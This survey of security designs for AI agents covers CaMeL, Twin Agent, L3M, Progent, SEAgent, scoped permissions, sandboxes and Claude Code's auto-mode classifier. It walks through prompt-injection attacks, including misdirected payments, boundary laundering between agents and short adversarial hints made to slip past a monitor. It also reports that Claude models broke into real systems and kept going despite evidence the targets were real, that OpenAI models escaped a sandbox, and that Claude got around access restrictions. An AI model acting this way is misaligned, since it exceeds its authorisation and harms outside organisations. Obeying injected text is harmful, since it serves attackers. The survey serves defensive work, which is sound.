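Willison's two-model pattern from 2023 deals with this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the acting model's prompt. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. An ordinary program, called the controller, sits between them and moves data without showing it to the privileged model.

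Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it in a named variable, then a command to summarize that variable. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary in a second variable. The privileged model then sends a command to display the second variable to the user. Because the privileged model handles only the variables' names, an instruction hidden in the email cannot reach it.

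The one exception is when the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories. The controller may pass the result on after checking that it belongs to the set, because a category such as "invoice" cannot contain an instruction.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through defeats it. An attacker can also use an injected summary to target the user, for example by asking him to copy scrambled text containing his private data into an outside website.

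Another gap in the pattern is that an attacker who cannot change which actions the agent takes may still be able to change the data it uses. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a meeting time. A malicious message cannot add a step to this plan, but it can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the agent will then send the meeting time to the attacker.

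CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program, using only the user's request and other trusted information. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value's labels carry over to anything calculated from it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the organisation's policies and allows or refuses the call. In the example, a policy against sending messages to addresses taken from untrusted text would stop the misdirected message.

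Policies like this are hard to write for some jobs. Nikolaou and colleagues include a policy that forbids a payment if untrusted text influenced the recipient or the amount. In procurement, the amount normally comes from the vendor's invoice, so this policy would block ordinary payments. The organisation would need a trusted source for the amount, such as a signed contract or an employee's confirmation.

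In April 2025, Willison described CaMeL as rare, real progress after two and a half years of work on prompt injection. Researchers have mostly tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which assistants carry out office, travel and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the tools' output. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while task performance stayed comparable.

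*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger drop in completed tasks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an undefended agent completed 61.9% of AgentDojo tasks, and attacks against it succeeded 41.5% of the time. CaMeL reduced successful attacks to zero but completed only 30.9% of the tasks. Part of the drop came from the researchers allowing the privileged model three attempts at a plan instead of ten, to save computing time. But they give the original result for this model as about 35%, still far below the undefended agent. Stronger models may lose less, since CaMeL depends on the model's ability to write a good plan before it has seen the data.

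That requirement makes CaMeL a poor fit for work such as debugging, where each step depends on the result of the last one. It suits tasks with predictable steps, including much of procurement.

Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, also named CaMeLoT, checks a plan before any of it runs. CaMeL examines each tool call as it happens, so a plan with a forbidden last step can use up time and money before it fails. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a simplified model of every path it could take and checks those paths against rules about order. One rule is that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval from the incident-response team. If a plan breaks this rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model the offending path so that the planning model can add the missing approval. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

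### Handoffs between protected agents

CaMeL protects one agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several agents remain safe together if each runs CaMeL. The researchers built a system with three agents, all using GPT-5.2. One could query a database, another could send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator instructed the other two. The user asked the orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

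The attack did not change the plans of the database agent or the orchestrator, because their planning models never received the planted text. The orchestrator then put the summary into a sentence telling the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole sentence, including the planted instruction, as a request from its user, so its planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

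Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" because one agent trusts text that the agent before it treated as untrusted. They ran the agents without any data policies, but a policy might not have helped, because the outside address appeared in what looked like the user's own words.

The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff two channels. One carries instructions that the sending agent wrote from trusted information, and the other carries data. The receiving agent's planning model gets the instructions but only a reference to the data. In the example, it would get an instruction to send a certain item to Julie but would not see the item's contents.

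On a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap left by protecting each agent separately is predictable, and an attacker who knows about it can target it, as the researchers did. The agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

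For the procurement agents, this means the agent that reads the vendor's email should never write the payer's instructions. An orchestrator that has not read the email can tell the payer to pay an invoice, and the payer can receive the invoice's details separately as data.

### Limiting what crosses the barrier

Some jobs require the acting model to have information from untrusted text. A coding agent, for example, cannot fix a bug if it knows nothing about the bug report. In Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent, an Explore Agent reads the untrusted material but cannot take privileged actions. At each step it may send a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task, to a Safe Agent, which can take those actions but cannot read the material itself.

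The Explore Agent can see the Safe Agent's work so far, so it needs to supply only what is missing for the next step, and a short hint is often enough. Hu and colleagues say that successful attacks on recent models tend to need long persuasive passages, which would not fit in a hint. A separate model also checks each hint and blocks it if it looks like an injection.

The researchers tested Twin Agent on 232 software bugs with malicious instructions planted in the bug reports. An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs but followed the planted instructions 97% of the time. An agent that received nothing from the bug reports was immune to the attacks but fixed no bugs. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% and followed none of the planted instructions. On AgentDojo, it completed 62.9% of tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, and attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time. It did worse on AgentDojo's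 Slack tasks, where completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

These attacks were not tailored to Twin Agent's design, so Hu and colleagues wrote some that were. They used an automated search to find short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent, then planted instructions telling the Explore Agent to copy the hints word for word. In a separate test of this step, the Explore Agent copied them every time. The malicious hints got past the checking model in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent obeyed them in 11, or 4.7% of the total. When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, none of the attacks succeeded. The failures therefore seem to depend partly on chance, so an attacker who can try repeatedly might still succeed.

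Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as the undefended coding agent, and it has no formal guarantee. A longer hint limit helped the Safe Agent fix more bugs but also gave attackers more space for an attack. The 100-character limit reflects how vulnerable current models are to short attacks, so a designer would have to retest it with each new model.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter barrier. L3M is Amazon's system for running agents, written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In one pattern it supports, an agent sorts bug reports without reading them. For each report, the agent runs a small program that starts a temporary agent with no access to the project or the network. The program asks the temporary agent a question, such as whether the report describes a new fault in a certain component. It accepts only "yes",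 "no" or "unclear", and changes any other reply to "unclear".

A malicious report can take over the temporary agent, but it can then choose only which of three words the agent answers with, which is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per question. Even with this limit, a malicious report could still get a serious fault dismissed with a false "no". Similarly, an eight-digit invoice amount carries less than 27 bits, which is too little for an instruction but enough for an overcharge.

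Eisenach and colleagues apply the same reasoning to information going out. A private agent can read a company's source code but has no network access, and a research agent can search the web but cannot read the code. They communicate only by messages. Let S be the source code, M the private agent's messages, E everything the research agent sends out and Z the public information. If M has a fixed total length of k bytes, then

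I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits.

Here I measures how much one thing reveals about another, and H measures how much information the messages can hold. The research agent learns about the code only from the messages, M, so it cannot reveal more about the code than M contains, however many websites it contacts. If the messages total 200 bytes, at most 1,600 bits can leak, which is a tiny fraction of a large body of code but more than enough to hold a password.

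The limit holds only if the agents have no other way to signal each other, such as shared files or the timing of messages. L3M does not yet enforce a limit on message length, so an organisation would have to add one.

### Separating writing from running

L3M also divides the work of building software, where an attacker who controls an agent could write harmful code and then run it. The build has three stages:

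1. **Fetch.** The builder agent downloads the outside software that the project needs. This stage has network access but sees only public lists of required packages, not the private source code.
2. **Build.** The same agent turns the source code into a finished program. This stage can read the source code but has no network access.
3. **Run.** A separate runner agent runs the finished program. It has no network access, cannot change the program and can write only to a new output folder.

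The parent agent that oversees the builder and the runner uses a digest to tell the runner which program to run. The digest is a short code calculated from the program's exact contents, so if anyone alters the program, its digest no longer matches. An attacker who takes over the builder can produce a harmful program but cannot run it, while one who takes over the runner can run only the program the runner was given and cannot send the results anywhere.

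Network access never returns after a stage has seen the private code. If the build needs a package that isn't on the list, it fails, and somebody has to correct the list and start again. This is inconvenient for developers, but it prevents an attacker from using an injected instruction about a "missing" package to restore the connection.

The division is incomplete. Build scripts and compiler add-ons can run code while software is being built, so the build stage needs its own sandbox, whoever runs the finished program. If the builder produces a harmful program and the parent agent passes it on without checking it, the program will still run. It would have no network connection and only one writable folder, which limits the damage but does not make its output trustworthy.

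The staged build and the other two patterns are optional. Eisenach and colleagues note that L3M allows a person to give one agent both the private source code and unrestricted network access.

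## The case for one agent with limits enforced outside the model

Dividing authority among agents works best when the agents share little information with each other, but an agent that knows less about a job may do it worse. Some engineers therefore keep one agent that sees everything relevant to the task, and check each action it tries to take. They think security depends on the agent's permissions, and that the number of agents mainly affects the quality of the work.

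### Why splitting the work can spoil it

Walden Yan of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, gives a hypothetical example in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). A user asks for a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. A lead agent assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first subagent misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The lead agent then has to combine two pieces that do not fit.

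Yan advises giving each agent the full record of what the others have done, because the user's original request is not enough. By the time the lead agent divides the work, it has usually learned details from talking to the user and calling tools, and any of them may affect what the request means. Even with the full record, two subagents working at the same time cannot see each other's current work, so both may understand the request and still draw the bird and the background in different styles. Yan explains that "actions carry implicit decisions". The agent drawing the bird has to choose a style that nobody has discussed, and the agent drawing the background chooses a different one.

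Yan's default is a single agent that takes one step at a time, so each action can draw on everything before it. On very long tasks, the record of these steps becomes too long for the model to read. Yan suggests using another model to compress it, which he admits is hard to get right.

Yan's argument is about reliability and rests on examples rather than measurements. It is still a problem for designs that divide agents for security, because those designs stop attacks by withholding context. For example, a procurement agent that pays invoices but receives only an invoice number and an amount cannot notice that the contract included a discount.

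Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had found some multi-agent arrangements that worked. In most of them, one agent makes all the changes and the others contribute only "intelligence", such as advice or criticism. For example, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best if it has seen none of Devin's earlier work, the opposite of what Yan advised in 2025. He thinks a fresh reviewer questions what Devin took for granted, and that models make poorer decisions as their prompts get longer.

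Cognition also let a cheaper model consult a more capable one. This worked poorly when the cheaper model was too weak to detect when it needed help, but it worked well when both models were strong. For larger jobs, a manager agent now divides the work among child agents and combines the results. This loosens the rule that only one agent makes changes, since the child agents make them too. Yan still considers free negotiation among large networks of agents "mostly a distraction".

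A reviewer like Cognition's does not provide separation of duty, because Devin decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on. The agent that writes the code still has all the permissions needed to do damage, so something outside it has to limit what it can do.

### Checking a payment request

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning. Such a control always returns the same result for the same request, regardless of the text in the agent's prompt.

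Ordinary permissions are deterministic but often too coarse. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), from a company that sells login and authorisation services, describes a customer-support agent that issues small goodwill refunds. The agent is given "billing:write", the only suitable permission in the billing system, which also lets it refund any amount, change any customer's payment method and cancel any subscription. If a user asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, the permission system won't stop the agent from issuing it.

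Auth0 replaces this permission with a rule about the amount. The check works as follows:

1. An administrator records that the support agent may refund order 12345, with a limit of $50.
2. The agent tries to refund $75. The software that runs the agent sends the agent's identity, the order and the amount to a separate authorisation program.
3. The authorisation program finds the record and tests whether the refund is less than or equal to the limit. Since 75 is more than 50, the test fails.
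4. The authorisation program refuses the request, and the software asks a person to approve the refund.

The authorisation program ignores any limit in the request and uses the recorded one, so a hijacked agent cannot raise its own limit by claiming a higher figure.

| Request | With "billing:write" | With the $50 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refund $75 | Allowed | Refused |
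| Refund $10,000 | Allowed | Refused |
| Cancel a subscription | Allowed | Refused, because no rule permits it |

An organisation can also keep a broad permission and add a rule that limits its use. In an example from AWS, a user with the permission "payment:process" may transfer funds only if the amount is below $10,000.

Rules are enforced exactly as written, including any mistakes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That mistake is harmless, but a mistake that allowed too much might not be. Cedar, the language these rules are written in, reduces the risk by refusing any request that no rule permits. A rule that forbids an action also overrides any rule that permits it.

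A limit on each payment does not limit the total. An agent with the $50 rule could still lose $10,000 through 200 separate refunds, unless the organisation also checks a running total. The rule also doesn't prevent small refunds to customers who don't deserve them.

Where the check happens also matters. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that intercepts tool calls and evaluates them outside the agent's code, but the gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. Microsoft recommends that every tool and service check permissions again instead of relying on an earlier component's check.

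### Credentials for a single task

An agent that holds a permanent key has the key's full authority even during tasks that don't need it. In Auth0's design, a separate component keeps the permanent keys. Once a customer's refund passes the rules, the software running the agent obtains a token that expires within minutes and covers only refunds to that customer. The software presents the token to the billing service and discards it. The model never sees the token, so an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal it.

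An attacker who takes over the agent between tasks finds no credential for refunds, but during a task the attacker can still request any refund the rules allow.

A token can be narrower still. *RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a standard way for software to specify exactly what it is requesting authorisation to do. The document, published by the internet standards body IETF, includes an example request to pay 123.50 euros to one merchant's bank account. If the procurement agent had to obtain a token like this for each invoice, an attacker could not use the token to pay anyone else. The account number would have to come from a trusted record, because otherwise the attacker could insert their own account number into the request.

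Microsoft recommends giving each agent a lasting identity but time-limited privileges, so that its access falls back to a minimum after each task. A single agent could investigate a fault in a read-only role, then switch to a separate role for a few minutes to repair it. This gives some of the benefit of separate reading and writing agents without dividing the context. However, an instruction the agent picked up while investigating can still influence the repair.

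### Acting for a user without becoming the user

Agents often work on behalf of a particular person. The easiest way to set this up is impersonation, in which the agent uses the person's credential. It then has all of the person's permissions, and its actions appear in the logs as the person's. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and receives only part of the person's access. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how software can request tokens for either arrangement.

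The software company Red Hat built a demonstration of delegation in which

effective permissions = the user's permissions ∩ the agent's permissions.

The symbol ∩ means that the agent can use only the permissions that appear in both sets. Bob, a user with access to finance and administration documents, asks for help from an agent with access to finance and engineering documents. Through this agent, he can open only finance documents and public ones. Of the five documents in the demonstration, Bob can open three by himself and two through the agent. Another agent has access to every department, but it cannot show Bob the personnel documents because he has no right to them.

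If the agent passes the work to a second agent, the permissions can only shrink further. The token lists everyone in the chain, so an investigator can trace a request back to Bob.

This rule would have protected the billing file in Hardy's Tymshare story, because the compiler could have written only to files that both it and the user were allowed to change. But it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its usage statistics, because the user had no right to change that file. Programs with tasks of their own sometimes have to use their own permissions. Red Hat's demonstration refuses every request that isn't made on behalf of a user, so it would not suit a procurement agent that processes invoices overnight.

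Delegation also gives little protection if the user has the permission that the attacker wants. If an agent works for a finance officer who can make payments, and the agent is also permitted to make them, an attacker can still use a malicious invoice to trigger a payment.

### Rules that change during a task

A fixed rule works for refunds because the job hardly varies. But when an agent takes open-ended requests, nobody can write rules for every task in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules from the user's request and enforces them with ordinary software. The rules specify which tools the agent may call and with what inputs, and Progent blocks all other calls.

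Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent needs more tools to do this, so the model proposes wider rules, which require approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This rule is narrower, so it takes effect automatically.

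One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Progent blocks the attempt because no rule allows the agent to send email. The injection might also fool the model that writes the rules into proposing one that allows sending, but that rule would need approval because it would widen the agent's permissions.

If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

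A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Progent tests this with a solver, a program that works out whether any tool call could satisfy the new rules but not the old ones. The set of allowed actions therefore cannot grow unless somebody approves.

In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the rules, to represent a careless user. Attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The approval requirement cannot have caused this reduction, which shows that the model usually wrote sensible rules. When they kept the first set of rules throughout the task, attacks succeeded only 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the first set and every later expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed updates expanded the rules, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

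Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to choose his product from several valid options. A dishonest vendor could influence a procurement agent in the same way, and the resulting purchase would comply with every rule.

### Rules about where information came from

Progent's rules are based on the requested action, but other rules take account of what influenced it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules that individual programs cannot relax. SEAgent labels every tool, agent and database with information such as whether a source is trusted and how much harm a tool could do. While the agents work, SEAgent tracks which of them have passed information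 to which others.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user installs a web-search agent from an unverified supplier. It secretly sends a request to open the front door to the agent that controls the smart lock. The lock agent is a confused deputy here. It has permission to open the door, so a check of its permissions would find nothing wrong. SEAgent detects a path from an unverified agent through the lock agent to a highly sensitive tool. A rule forbids any such path, so SEAgent blocks the request without having to judge the wording of the message.

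Another SEAgent rule blocks sensitive changes based on information from an untrusted outside source. In procurement, this would block ordinary payments, as would a similar CaMeL policy. The organisation could label vendors' email as trusted, but that would again let an attacker use it to influence payments.

Cedar and Progent refuse an action that no rule matches, but SEAgent allows it, so a missing rule or a wrong label can let an attack through. The organisation in the procurement scenario misjudged the compromised tool and might well have mislabelled it in SEAgent too. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted supplier, so their tests do not cover this case.

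### Sandboxes and the cost of refusals

Anyone writing a rule for tool calls has to predict what a request will do from its wording, which is difficult when the tool is a shell. A sandbox applies its limits when a program tries to open a file or connect to a network, however the agent worded the command.

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), attack success fell from 98.3% with no limits to 7.7% with the complete system. Without the sandbox, it was 30.8%, so the sandbox stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the other limits. The complete system also denied 11.1% of benign tasks.

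The table lists these results alongside those for Progent and SEAgent. The attacks and tasks differed between evaluations, so the figures do not show which system is best.

| Source and test | Attack success without limits | Attack success with limits | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Agents completed about as many tasks as before |
| Shi and colleagues, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% | Agents completed about as many tasks as before |
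| Ji and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0% | On another benchmark, SEAgent wrongly blocked 5.13% of tasks with three or more tools and none of the simpler ones |
| Jing, own benchmark | 98.3% | 7.7% | The system denied 11.1% of benign tasks |

SEAgent's 5.13% amounts to only two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers had labelled Wikipedia as untrusted, so SEAgent blocked the second step. They suggest labelling it as trusted in real use, although anyone can edit most of its pages.

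SEAgent has another drawback when it manages the agent's memory between requests. Agents made the correct tool calls 68.29% of the time, compared with 72.97% for an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call this difference modest, but on tasks with two tools the score fell from 74.39% to 50.00%.

Refusals can also lead people to weaken the limits. When a SEAgent rule requires the user's decision, the user can choose "always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception. The Frontier Model Forum notes a similar difficulty with permissions that expire after each task. Much of an agent's value comes from recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day, and a user who has to renew its access each morning may prefer to leave the permission in place.

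### When the limit is missing

All these limits depend on somebody setting them up correctly. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to be working in a simulation and were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the tests were connected to the internet.

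Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests. Neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, when it searched old records after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by its July report had not noticed anything.

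Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. This supports the case for outside limits, but it also shows how much can depend on one of them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The statement in the prompt did not close the connection, and it may have encouraged the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

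With the connection open, the outcome depended on how each model behaved. One stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while others continued despite strong evidence that theirs were real too. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

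Each run involved a single Claude model, but using several narrow agents would not necessarily have helped, because any agent in the same environment could have used the same open connection.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision. It also wants prompts to include the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of a statement that no access exists. Its own automated monitor can block an attempted escape before the tool call runs. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests and found more sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

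Checking the configuration addresses only one way a sandbox can fail. In the case that prompted Anthropic's search, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

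## The case for a broadly empowered agent under supervision

Suppose a vendor writes to ask why an invoice is still unpaid. To answer, the procurement agent has to find the invoice, compare it with the contract, look up the delivery in the warehouse's records and see whether someone in finance has put a hold on the payment. If half the goods never arrived, it also has to contact the carrier. An agent with access only to mail and contracts couldn't check the warehouse records, so it would pass the question to an employee.

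Some developers and users would rather give one agent access to all these systems and supervise what it does with them. They accept that such an agent could do more harm than a narrow one, and rely on people, other models and records of its actions to prevent or repair that harm.

### Why people want broad access

Nobody could have listed in advance the permissions needed to answer the vendor's question, because whether the agent needs to contact the carrier depends on what it finds in the warehouse records. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Lists of approved commands need the same upkeep. Anthropic reports that its customer Garner Health stopped depending on such lists when it switched all 550 employees to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's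 actions.

Refusals and requests for approval also slow work down. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and shell command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with this default "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Tasks have since become much larger. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (write it in a form a computer can check), which is too long for anyone to sit and approve each command.

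That example supports long unattended runs more than broad access, because an agent can write a proof with access to little more than a folder and a proof checker. The large software migrations in the same announcement probably support broad access better, since a migration can change code that belongs to many teams. Much of the appeal of personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers, also comes from having access to so many of the user's accounts and files.

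Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who had begun building his own system to send an agent's sensitive actions to a person for review. He dropped it when auto mode came out. "I use auto mode for 100 percent of my coding work," he says, usually in three or four sessions at once. He makes an exception for work that affects other teams. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks the review before it goes out. Anthropic published this story to promote its product, so the exception may be more informative than the rest of it.

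Anthropic also found that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, though this may be partly because busy programmers are more likely to adopt auto mode.

### Gwern's argument from competition

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would favour AI systems that take actions themselves. He was responding to a proposal to make advanced AI safe by limiting it to "Tool AI", which only classifies, predicts and answers questions while people approve and carry out every action.

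Gwern thought limiting AIs to being tools would fail for two reasons. An AI that acts for itself is worth more to its owner because it does not have to wait for a person. It should also become more intelligent, because it can learn which data to collect, which outside resources to use and how long to spend on a problem, whereas people have to make those choices for a tool.

Gwern's essay appeared three years before Drexler's report on AI services, and its argument applies only partly to his proposal. Drexler's services can act within their bounded tasks, so they are not tools in Gwern's sense. The economic argument still applies wherever a person has to connect the services. If one company's employees carry information between a contract service and a payment service, a competitor whose agent handles both will answer the vendor sooner. Drexler's supporters could reply that software can make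 those connections too. In that case, the only disadvantage of narrow services is any time and information lost in the handoffs.

Gwern was right about the demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, warns that agents will not stay docile, but it accepts that AI companies build them because it makes business sense and their users want them. Gwern's claim about intelligence has a more mixed record, since language models gained much of their ability by predicting fixed collections of text and were trained on actions later.

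Competition explains why companies will offer broad agents and why customers will buy them, but it is not evidence that either group can do so safely. A company could easily adopt a broad agent to keep up with its rivals and then lose money when an attacker hijacks it.

### What supervision can catch, and when

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report for the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm and understanding an incident afterwards. The usual forms of supervision differ a good deal in which of these they allow.

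| Form of supervision | What it can stop before harm | What it offers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Any action that the person recognises as dangerous | A record of who approved the action |
| Review by a second model | Any action that the model recognises as dangerous | A record of what the model blocked and allowed |
| Logs | Nothing, unless someone watches them live | Evidence of what the agent did and, if they include its prompts, what it had read |
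| Undo | Nothing | Recovery of changed or deleted data, but not of leaked data |
| Spending limit | Payments above the limit | Nothing for wrongful payments below it |

Approval prompts and second-model review are the only two that can stop an unexpected harmful action of any kind, so the case for broad access depends heavily on how well they work. (A prompt that the user cannot skip also reduces what the agent can do alone.)

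### How carefully people review

Anthropic says that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. It had earlier put the figure at 93%, and *the human in the loop illusion*, published in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cited that figure to argue that human approval was not working as a meaningful safeguard. Anthropic also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

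A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. To test reviewers directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

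Auto mode's classifier, the model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals also show how often the two agreed:

| | Person rejected | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the human reviewers and the classifier would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%) and let 110 through. The reviewers therefore added very little to the classifier in this test.

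The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to protect. Programmers may be more careful with their own projects, though their settings do not suggest much caution. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Among active users of the command-line version, 5% have a rule that allows any shell command. Another 43% allow anything that runs through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much.

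People do push back on more substantial questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a single shell command because it shows what the agent means to achieve, and there are far fewer plans to read. This suggests an organisation could get more from human reviewers by asking them less often. However, users approve a plan before the agent has read most of its material, so their approval cannot catch an instruction that arrives later in a vendor's email.

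### How well a second model reviews

In auto mode, the classifier checks each tool call before it runs for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks a call, the agent can look for a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code resumes asking a person for approval.

The classifier needs context because the same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. For example, "git reset --hard" returns a project to its last saved version, which destroys any unsaved work. Anthropic now gives the classifier information about whether there is unsaved work and whether the destination of an upload is public or private. The classifier should never approve sending secrets outside, even at the user's request, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command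 personally.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, and the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

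Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave the classifier a harder test by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic points out that Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the classifier should miss a smaller share of dangerous actions in ordinary use. Even so, if each attack had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

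Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several agents, using versions available in July 2026. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% when a second model reviewed its actions, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

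No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and research by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues suggests that attacks tailored to a particular defence succeed much more often.

### Logs, undo and spending limits

Logs help an organisation only if it can find the incidents recorded in them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records for break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of records containing the January break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. It found no further incidents of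 similar severity. Few organisations could search on this scale, and even Anthropic found the January break-in seven months late.

Undo works best for changes to data that the organisation controls. On Anthropic's scale for grading harm, which runs from 0 to 10, something like overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A user can recreate the scratch file, and an administrator with a recent backup can restore the rows, but nobody can undo the leak once outsiders have seen the code.

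Other actions are hard to reverse because they involve people outside the organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases in the report involved American government websites. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal, but whoever receives a form may act on it before anyone can withdraw it.

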